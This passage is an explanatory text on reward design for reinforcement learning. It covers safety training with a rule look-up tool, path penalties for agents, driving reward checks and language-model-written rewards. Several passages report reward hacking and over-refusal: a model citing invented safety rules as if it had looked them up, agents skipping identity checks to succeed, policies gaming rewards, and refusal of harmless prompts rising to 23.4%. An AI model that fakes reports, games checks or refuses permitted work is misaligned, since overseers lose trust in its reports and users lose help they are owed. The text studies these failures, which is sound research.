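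The model was looking up rules too often, so Wang and colleagues tried subtracting 0.1 from the reward for each look-up on a sensitive prompt. Within 50 training steps, the model had stopped looking up rules for those prompts altogether. The same arithmetic probably explains this failure. When every response in a group is otherwise perfect, rewards of 1.4 and 1.5 also become −1 and +1, so a tiny penalty has the same effect as a large one. They prefer to leave the reward unchanged and give more weight to whichever kind of response, with or without a look-up, is rarer in the group.

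The table shows results for Qwen3-4B at different stages of the method. Over-refusal is the percentage of harmless prompts that the model refuses, averaged over five tests, or over four when OR-Bench is excluded.

| Stage | Safe responses | Over-refusal | Without OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.7% | 6.0% | 2.6% |
| With the look-up tool | 92.8% | 23.4% | 9.5% |
| After imitating examples | 96.0% | 16.3% | 8.6% |
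| After training on the reward | 98.9% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

The reward made the model safer and cut the refusals that the earlier stages had introduced. The sensitive training prompts came from the OR-Bench collection, which makes the return to 6.0% less impressive. On the other four tests, the final model still refuses more than twice as often as the original. The same safety classifier, Qwen3Guard, supplied both the training scores and the test results, so some of the improvement may come from the model learning what that classifier accepts.

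### Penalising the path of an agent

A language-model agent can reach the right result in the wrong way, for example by skipping a bank's identity check. A reward based only on the outcome can't discourage this and may encourage it, because shortcuts often raise the success rate. *RLVP* (July 2026) therefore adds a second signal. A program checks each action against fixed rules, subtracts a penalty for a forbidden action and adds a credit for a required one. The tasks include system administration and customer service, with rules such as reading a file before changing it and not repeating a request that someone has just refused.

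The second signal also helps when every attempt fails. GRPO learns only from differences within a group, so if all the attempts at a task earn 0, it learns nothing. Write O for the outcome reward, Φ for the score from the rules and β for its weight. The variance of the total reward R within a group is

$$\mathrm{Var}(R)=\mathrm{Var}(O)+\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi)+2\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(O,\Phi).$$

If all the attempts fail, the first and last terms are zero, but the middle term is nonzero as long as some attempts break more rules than others.

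Agents trained on outcomes alone solved the administration and customer-service tasks but broke a rule in nearly every episode. With the second signal, violations fell to near zero and success stayed high. On TerminalBench, where agents type real commands, harmful actions fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. Productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13, so the agent wasn't avoiding harm just by doing less. But it completed only 9.7% of the tasks, compared with 12.2% without the penalty, a difference within the noise. It is still unclear whether the penalty works as well for an agent that usually succeeds.

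*RLVP* gives four design rules:

1. Penalise specific actions that a program can check, never a lack of progress, because an agent can avoid unproductive steps by taking no steps.
2. Keep the outcome reward as the main signal.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the correct action.
4. Make sure that the agent sometimes takes the correct action early in training, and that it can't fake the action.

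The evidence for the second rule is the collapse under a penalty alone, mentioned earlier, which happened in theorem proving. There, a proof checker flags each step that contains an error, and the surest way to avoid errors is not to attempt a proof. Adding a credit for progress while keeping a penalty rescued one of three runs. Theorem proving is a harsh test of penalties because failed steps are a normal part of finding a proof. A rule against deleting a database doesn't interfere with the task in this way.

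The fourth rule matters when the agent would never find the correct action by itself. In one task, the agent had to read an access file and request permission before writing to a protected file. Otherwise, the system reported success but wrote nothing. No agent trained on rewards alone solved this task, even when its instructions included the permission rule, because a reward can't reinforce an action the agent never takes. After a single demonstration, the agent succeeded every time.

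### When the reward rises and the work does not improve

Wang and colleagues included the factor P_h to counter one form of reward hacking. In early tests, their models' responses sometimes cited invented safety rules as if the models had looked them up. A classifier that checks only whether the final answer is safe would give such a response full reward. The transcript shows whether a look-up took place, so a second model can check the response against it and set the reward to zero if a claimed look-up is missing.

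Rewarding good working habits can also increase those habits without improving results. In a software-repair test, *RLVP* gave an 8-billion-parameter model credit for running tests and making edits. Productive actions rose from about 1.5 per episode to 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in the other. Penalised habits, such as repeating a failed command, became rarer, but the model still fixed essentially no bugs.

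A designer without checkable rules might ask a language model to judge each action. In an airline customer-service task, a model that reviewed its own attempts predicted failures fairly well, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.63, compared with 0.23 for fixed rules. But when the same review was used as the training reward, average task reward fell from 0.01 to 0, while training on outcomes alone raised it from 0.09 to 0.50. Training on the fixed rules raised it only to 0.35, because the rules covered which changes to a booking were permitted but not which one the customer wanted.

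In another customer-service test, the judge caught every violation that a fixed rule caught and raised few false alarms, at a rate of about 6%. Using the fixed rule as the reward still led to fewer violations, 0.38 per episode against 0.94 with the judge. *RLVP* attributes the judge's failure to its false alarms and calls the fixed rule decisive in every run. The claim about every run is too strong, because with three runs and a standard deviation of 0.44, at least one run under the fixed rule must have ended with roughly 0.9 or more violations per episode, about as many as under the judge.

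## Writing, testing and revising a reward function

A designer can find many faults in a reward function before training by calculating the reward it would give a few imagined outcomes. Driving is a useful test case because people agree about many of the outcomes. Almost everyone would rather leave a car parked than have it crash halfway to its destination, but many published driving reward functions score the crash higher.

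### Eight checks

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight checks for reward functions and applies them to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, the newest from 2020. Failing any of checks 1 to 4 means the reward function has a fault, while failing any of checks 5 to 8 is a warning.

1. *Unsafe shaping*: the reward includes hints about how to drive, and nothing shows that they leave the best policy unchanged.
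2. *Wrong preferences*: people agree that one trip is better than another, but the worse trip has the higher return.
3. *Wrong risk tolerance*: the reward favours a gamble that people would refuse.
4. *Loopholes*: trained agents keep misbehaving in a way that raises their return.
5. *Missing attributes*: the reward ignores something that matters, such as the comfort of passengers.
6. *Redundant attributes*: two terms measure the same outcome, as when a collision penalty and a repair-cost penalty both count damage to the car.
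7. *Trial and error*: the designer adjusted the reward until an agent performed well.
8. *Incomplete description*: the paper leaves out the reward function, the discount factor, the rules for ending an episode or the length of a time step.

Knox and colleagues studied ten of the papers in detail, largely by writing to their authors. The totals in the table vary because some papers lacked the information needed for a check.

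| Fault or warning | Papers |
|---|---|
| Shaping mixed into the reward | 13 of 19, and arguably 2 more |
| Crashing halfway ranks above staying parked | 7 of 9 |
| Accepts more crashes than a drunk teenage driver has | 9 of 9 |
| Designed by trial and error | 8 of 8 |
| Incomplete description of the problem | 9 of 10 |

### The crash rate a reward accepts

The third row comes from a calculation that any designer can repeat. Let p be the share of trips that end safely, with the rest ending in a crash halfway. The reward is indifferent between driving and staying parked when

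$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{safe trip}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash}),$$

where G is the return without discounting. At any lower p, the car should stay parked.

Suppose a trip is 10 km long, the agent receives reward in proportion to its progress, up to 1 for the whole route, and a crash subtracts P. A safe trip returns 1, a crash halfway returns 0.5 − P, and staying parked returns 0. Solving the equation gives p/(1 − p) = P − 0.5 safe trips for every crash. Including the half trip before the crash, that is P trips, or 10P kilometres, per crash. At that crash rate, driving and staying parked have the same expected return.

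| Crash penalty P | Return from a crash halfway | What the reward accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | A certain crash, in preference to staying parked |
| 10 | −9.5 | One crash per 100 km |
| 50,000 | −49,999.5 | One crash per 500,000 km |

If a completed trip earns a reward of 1, a crash penalty of 10 is too small, because it would allow a crash every ten trips. Even under the most cautious of the nine reward functions that Knox and colleagues could test, a driver who crashes 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old would be acceptable, by their rough estimate. One of the nine was written for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.

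With a penalty of 50,000, an untrained car could learn never to move, the same problem that stopped the island agent from exploring. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car learns to drive. The small penalty is a temporary aid to learning, so the final reward still reflects the risk that people would accept.

They also suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that the designer doesn't have to invent weights. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a passenger would pay $20 for a trip, one death is as bad as losing 580,000 trips. Comfort and obeying the law are harder to price.

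### Outcomes and hints

A driving reward can include both fuel cost and distance from the centre of the lane. Knox and colleagues call fuel cost a true attribute because it is an outcome people care about for its own sake. They treat distance from the centre as shaping because staying near the centre usually goes with good driving but doesn't matter for its own sake.

A true attribute can also conflict with safety. A penalty for fuel use discourages hard acceleration, even when accelerating would avoid a collision. If the weights are right, the penalty for a collision is so much larger that the car accelerates anyway, and any trade-off between fuel and collisions improves the overall result. But with a hint, training can raise the return while making the result worse. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.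 In the racing game, the designers reported that their cars missed the fastest line partly because the reward kept them near the middle of the track.

Even a true attribute can be hard to measure well. Suppose the reward is proportional to the share of the route completed. A taxi that always stops halfway scores the same on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second taxi.

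### CaRL and the case for a simple reward

Designers add hints because sparse rewards are hard to learn from. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, argue that driving agents can do without most of them if training uses enough data. Their reward at each step is

$$r_t = RC_t \prod_i p_{i,t} - T.$$

RC_t is the percentage of the route completed during the step, so a whole trip earns at most 100. Each factor p_i is 1 if the car obeys a soft rule, such as the speed limit, and less than 1 if it doesn't. A serious infraction ends the episode, so the car earns nothing for the rest of the route. T is an extra penalty, equal to 1 if the car collides or runs a red light and 0 otherwise. Progress is never negative here, so breaking a soft rule can't shrink a penalty the way it did for the lunar robot.

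They compared this reward with the one from an earlier planner called Roach, which also rewards the car for matching a desired speed, position and direction computed by hand-written rules. Under Roach's rules, the desired speed at a red light is zero, so a car stopped there gets the full speed reward. Some agents learned to exploit this by waiting through the green light for the next red one.

The table shows driving scores in the CARLA simulator. The score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced by a factor for every infraction. The mini-batch size is the number of samples in each training update.

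| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

On many routes, agents trained on Roach's reward with large batches got stuck in a policy of not driving, which still earned points for position and direction. The simple reward worked only with large batches. Large batches let many simulators run in parallel, so Jaeger and colleagues could train on 300 million samples with batches of 16,384, using eight GPUs for a week. The score rose to 64.

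Roach itself scored 22, and Think2Drive, another reinforcement-learning planner, scored 7. CaRL hit other vehicles about a seventh as often as Roach. An imitation-learning planner scored 62, and a rule-based planner scored 73 using information about upcoming scenarios that a real car wouldn't have. On a second simulator, nuPlan, CaRL trained on 500 million samples and scored 91.3 when other traffic replayed recorded movements and 90.6 when it reacted to the car. In the same two settings, the best earlier learned planner scored 89.6 and 82.7, and a rule-based planner scored 92.8 and 92.1.

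The 42-point lead over Roach overstates what the reward contributed, because Roach trained on 10 million samples with less suitable settings. With better settings and each reward at its preferred batch size, the scores were 38 and 34, a gap within the variation between runs. The simple reward's main advantage is that it kept working as training was scaled up. GIGAFLOW, a system from the same year, instead trained with randomly varied reward weights and chose among them afterwards. It scored about the same on nuPlan as CaRL's largest version (93.8 and 93.1), but used a trillion samples compared with CaRL's billion.

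CaRL's reward nevertheless fails the second of Knox and colleagues' checks. By the published formula, a crash halfway returns 50 − 1 = 49 and staying parked returns 0. Jaeger and colleagues kept the crash penalty T small so that an untrained agent would not lose points by starting to drive. A capable car still earns more by avoiding a crash, since a safe trip returns 100. But if a road is too dangerous for the car to drive well, the reward still favours driving over staying parked. The CARLA driving score has the same fault, because a crash reduces it without setting it to zero, whereas the nuPlan score becomes zero after a collision.

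### Tuning a reward to one algorithm

The batch-size experiment also shows that trial and error can be misleading. A designer who tested both rewards would have chosen Roach's at a batch size of 256 but CaRL's at 1,024.

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) measured how common such reversals are in a small grid world. Food lies in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Performance is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent isn't hungry. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

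They trained agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by the agents' performance. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the correlation between the old and new rankings was only 0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They also compared four algorithms on 107 rewards, and the rankings from any two algorithms had correlations between −0.08 and 0.25. One reward led to a total of 232,055 well-fed steps over 5,000 episodes with DDQN, but only 107 such steps with A2C.

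The user study had 30 participants from four US universities, mostly PhD students, who had all studied or used reinforcement learning. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same grid world, with a bonus for the ten best agents. On average, they tried 4.1 different rewards. Although the available algorithms could learn from the plain performance measure, 97% of participants added shaping.

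When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the submitted rewards had the right optimal policy, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners, so 53% of participants failed to write a reward that worked in every layout. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. Each number seems reasonable alone, but the policy that maximises this reward is to stand at the water forever and collect 0.3 per step. With food nine steps away, the agent has only a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of reaching it before becoming thirsty again. Most participants (83%) chose numbers by judging how good each situation was, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time.

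Booth and colleagues also report that 68% of participants (15 of the 22 they could assess) overfitted their reward to an algorithm or its settings. This figure is less telling than it sounds because the criterion was easy to meet. They counted a reward as overfitted if another one the participant had tried did better with any of three standard algorithms by at least 20,000 well-fed steps over 5,000 episodes. That is an average of only 4 of the 200 steps in each episode, and the participant may never have used that algorithm. But some cases were extreme, such as that of a participant who dropped a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN for one that scored 1,031.

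Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two situations. A designer can tune a separate shaping reward, since that changes how the agent is trained, not the task. A designer can also revise the task reward if an agent's behaviour reveals something new about what people want. An algorithm's failure to learn is not a good reason to change the task reward.

### Rewards written by language models

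Language models can now carry out this trial and error automatically. Most current methods follow Eureka, which Ma and colleagues released in 2023. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes one round of it on a task where a simulated robot arm presses a button:

1. A language model reads the task description and the simulator's code, and writes eight reward functions as short programs.
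2. A standard algorithm trains a policy on each one for a million steps.
3. The system measures how often each policy succeeds. Here the best reward led to 89% success and the worst to 0%.
4. The language model receives the best program, along with a record of how each of its terms changed during training, and revises it.

The same paper compared six methods of this kind on four sets of simulated tasks and found most of them about equally good. Of the 30 design choices it tested separately, only four clearly helped, all simple ones such as summarising the feedback. Later rounds added little, probably because they mostly adjusted the weights on existing terms.

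Policies that scored well on the benchmark did not always behave acceptably. On tasks where a humanoid robot had to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and two of the paper's authors judged all nine unnatural. Hand-written programs that hopped backwards or rocked in place earned about as much. A robot that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch scored well while pressing on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons at one point, about the weight of 300 kilograms. The judgement of unnaturalness rests on only two raters, but the force was measured. Force is hard to see on video, so a vision-language model that judged only images could easily miss it.

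*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examined why such rewards fail on grid tasks with several steps, such as finding a key, opening a door and reaching a goal. One recurring fault was *reward flooding*, in which small rewards for routine actions together outweigh the reward for finishing. One program gave 0.02 for every step forward, so fifty steps earned as much as the final reward of 1. The agent walked in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time. The other recurring fault was misreading the simulator, for example by using the wrong number for an action. More rarely, the bonuses were too small to matter.

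To fix this, they train the agent briefly, look for symptoms and ask the language model for a correction, up to three times. For example, a high reward with a success rate below 20% triggers a warning about reward hacking. The table gives success rates averaged over ten runs.

| Task | No shaping | Written in one attempt | Revised | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key, door and goal | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
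| Key in a corridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Gap in a line of lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |

The revised rewards did much better than the first attempts, but the diagnosis may not be the reason. The revision prompt also contained a general list of common mistakes. When Wang and colleagues kept the list and removed the specific warnings, success was still 87.6% on the first task and 70.7% on the second. They then added the same list and a full description of the simulator to the prompt for the first attempt, and repeated the comparison with three language models on both tasks. None of the six differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A designer should therefore start by giving the model a complete description and a list of known mistakes, which takes little effort.

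Machine-written rewards do not help on every task. On the lava task, the first attempts reduced success from 64.4% to 38.2%, and revision recovered only part of the loss.

### Confining the model to a potential function

A language model that writes the whole reward can change the task by mistake. If it supplies only a potential function, its errors can't change which policy is best, provided that the potential meets the usual conditions. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, do this for robot arms. The designer supplies a reward for reaching the goal. A small vision-language model then compares pairs of images and picks the one closer to the goal, and a network learns a score f(s) from its choices. The potential is

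$$\Phi(s)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s \text{ is terminal}\\ 0.9\,\sigma(f(s)) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where σ squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1. The goal reward is 1, so a potential of at most 0.9 ensures that a final step into the goal still earns something.

The vision-language models judged the images poorly, choosing the right one between 48% and 75% of the time, depending on the task. One model chose the second image in at least 80% of comparisons. The potential still sped up learning on all five main tasks, compared with the goal reward alone. Adding the learned score directly to the goal reward helped on two of the five and interfered with learning on the other three. In a test with artificial labels, the agent learned the task even when every label was wrong, though it started more slowly.

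Small mistakes in the formula can remove this protection. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, have a language model split a task into subgoals and score progress towards the current subgoal g. Their shaping reward is

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s',g) - \Phi(s,g).$$

The paper's proof that this never changes the best policy omits the case where the subgoal changes. Suppose the agent completes a subgoal, which raises its score from 0 to 1, and the next subgoal starts with a score of 0. For the terms to cancel, the agent would have to lose that 1 at the switch. Under this formula it keeps the 1, so the agent gets a bonus for every subgoal it completes.

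The error matters because language models propose unnecessary subgoals. Hounwanou and colleagues ran a test on 20 tasks in which plans had eight subgoals on average, 5.3 of which matched nothing in a human-written plan. With a final reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, a needless ten-step detour lowers the value of finishing by about 0.1 but can earn a bonus of nearly 1. Their numerical check did not reveal the error because its example has three states and no subgoals. Using the new subgoal g′ in the first term, γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g), would restore the guarantee.

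With a correct formula, neither flooding nor a misjudged image can make a wrong outcome the best one. But the restriction leaves several safety failures in place:

- The best policy still causes any harm that the designer's own reward ignores, and the language model can't repair the omission even if it notices it.
- If the designer's reward relies on a camera that the agent can cover, covering the camera can still be the best policy.
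- Accidents during training may increase, as they did on the lava map.

A designer who uses such a method still has to write the task reward and the safety cost by hand, and to test both.

### A worked test

Suppose a designer drafts a reward for 10 km car trips with a time limit of 30 minutes. It gives up to 100 points in proportion to progress along the route, adds 0.1 points for every second near the centre of the lane, and subtracts 20 points for a crash. The numbers are invented.

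The designer ranks four sample trips by hand before calculating any returns. From best to worst, they are a safe trip in 15 minutes, a safe trip in 30 minutes, staying parked in the lane, and a crash halfway, after 7.5 minutes. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns this kind of comparison into a score for how well a reward agrees with a person's preferences. It warns that the score will mislead if the stated preferences aren't the person's real ones.

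**Compare the ranking with the returns.** The table gives the returns under the draft and two revisions.

| Trip, from best to worst | Draft | Lane bonus replaced by a time charge | Crash penalty also raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, 15 minutes | 190 | 91 | 91 |
| Safe, 30 minutes | 280 | 82 | 82 |
| Parked | 180 | 0 | 0 |
| Crash halfway | 75 | 25.5 | −4.55 million |

The draft gives the slow trip the highest reward, because a slow car spends longer in the centre of the lane. The designer replaces the lane-centre hint with a true attribute, the passenger's time, and subtracts 0.01 per second once the car sets off. Now the slow trip ranks correctly, but a crash ranks above staying parked. Both versions order five of the six pairs correctly, but the second version's mistake is far more serious, so counting correct pairs isn't enough. To accept no more than one crash per 500,000 km, the designer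 needs a crash penalty of 91 × 50,000 = 4.55 million.

**To find failures that earn a high return**, the designer tries simple scripted behaviours, as in the humanoid test. A car that always stops halfway and ends the trip there earns 45.5, the same average as a car that completes half of its trips and declines the rest. Giving the 100 only on arrival fixes this, and a potential function can still reward progress along the way. If a suspicious behaviour appears later in training, the designer can edit it out of a recorded trip and recalculate the return, and a lower result means the reward has a loophole.

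The search should cover unusual roads as well as unusual behaviour. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that picks the environments most likely to expose a fault in a driving reward. With simulated designers, it led to better rewards than picking environments at random or by apparent difficulty. One of the most useful environments it found was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the reward caused a crash. The grid-world study also supports testing in varied environments, since many of its rewards worked in the easy layout but failed in the hard one.

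The designer runs training several times, with at least two algorithms or sets of settings. If one of them fails to learn, the designer changes the shaping but not the task reward. A penalty of 4.55 million is too large for most neural networks to learn from. Raising the penalty gradually delays this problem, while treating crashes as a separate cost, with a limit of 0.00002 crashes per trip, avoids it. At that limit, a batch of 1,000 trips would contain 0.02 crashes on average, so training would need a more frequent cost, such as near misses. That cost needs the same checks as the reward.

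**The designer measures performance and safety separately.** The designer tests the car on roads not used in the design and records the share of trips completed, the time taken and the number of crashes per kilometre, without combining them into one score. The designer also records physical measurements such as braking force, which video may not show. The amount of testing needed depends on the crash rate allowed. After 1,000 trips without a crash, the designer can be 95% confident only that the car crashes less than once per 3,300 km, approximately. Showing the same for one crash per 500,000 km takes about 150,000 trips without a crash.
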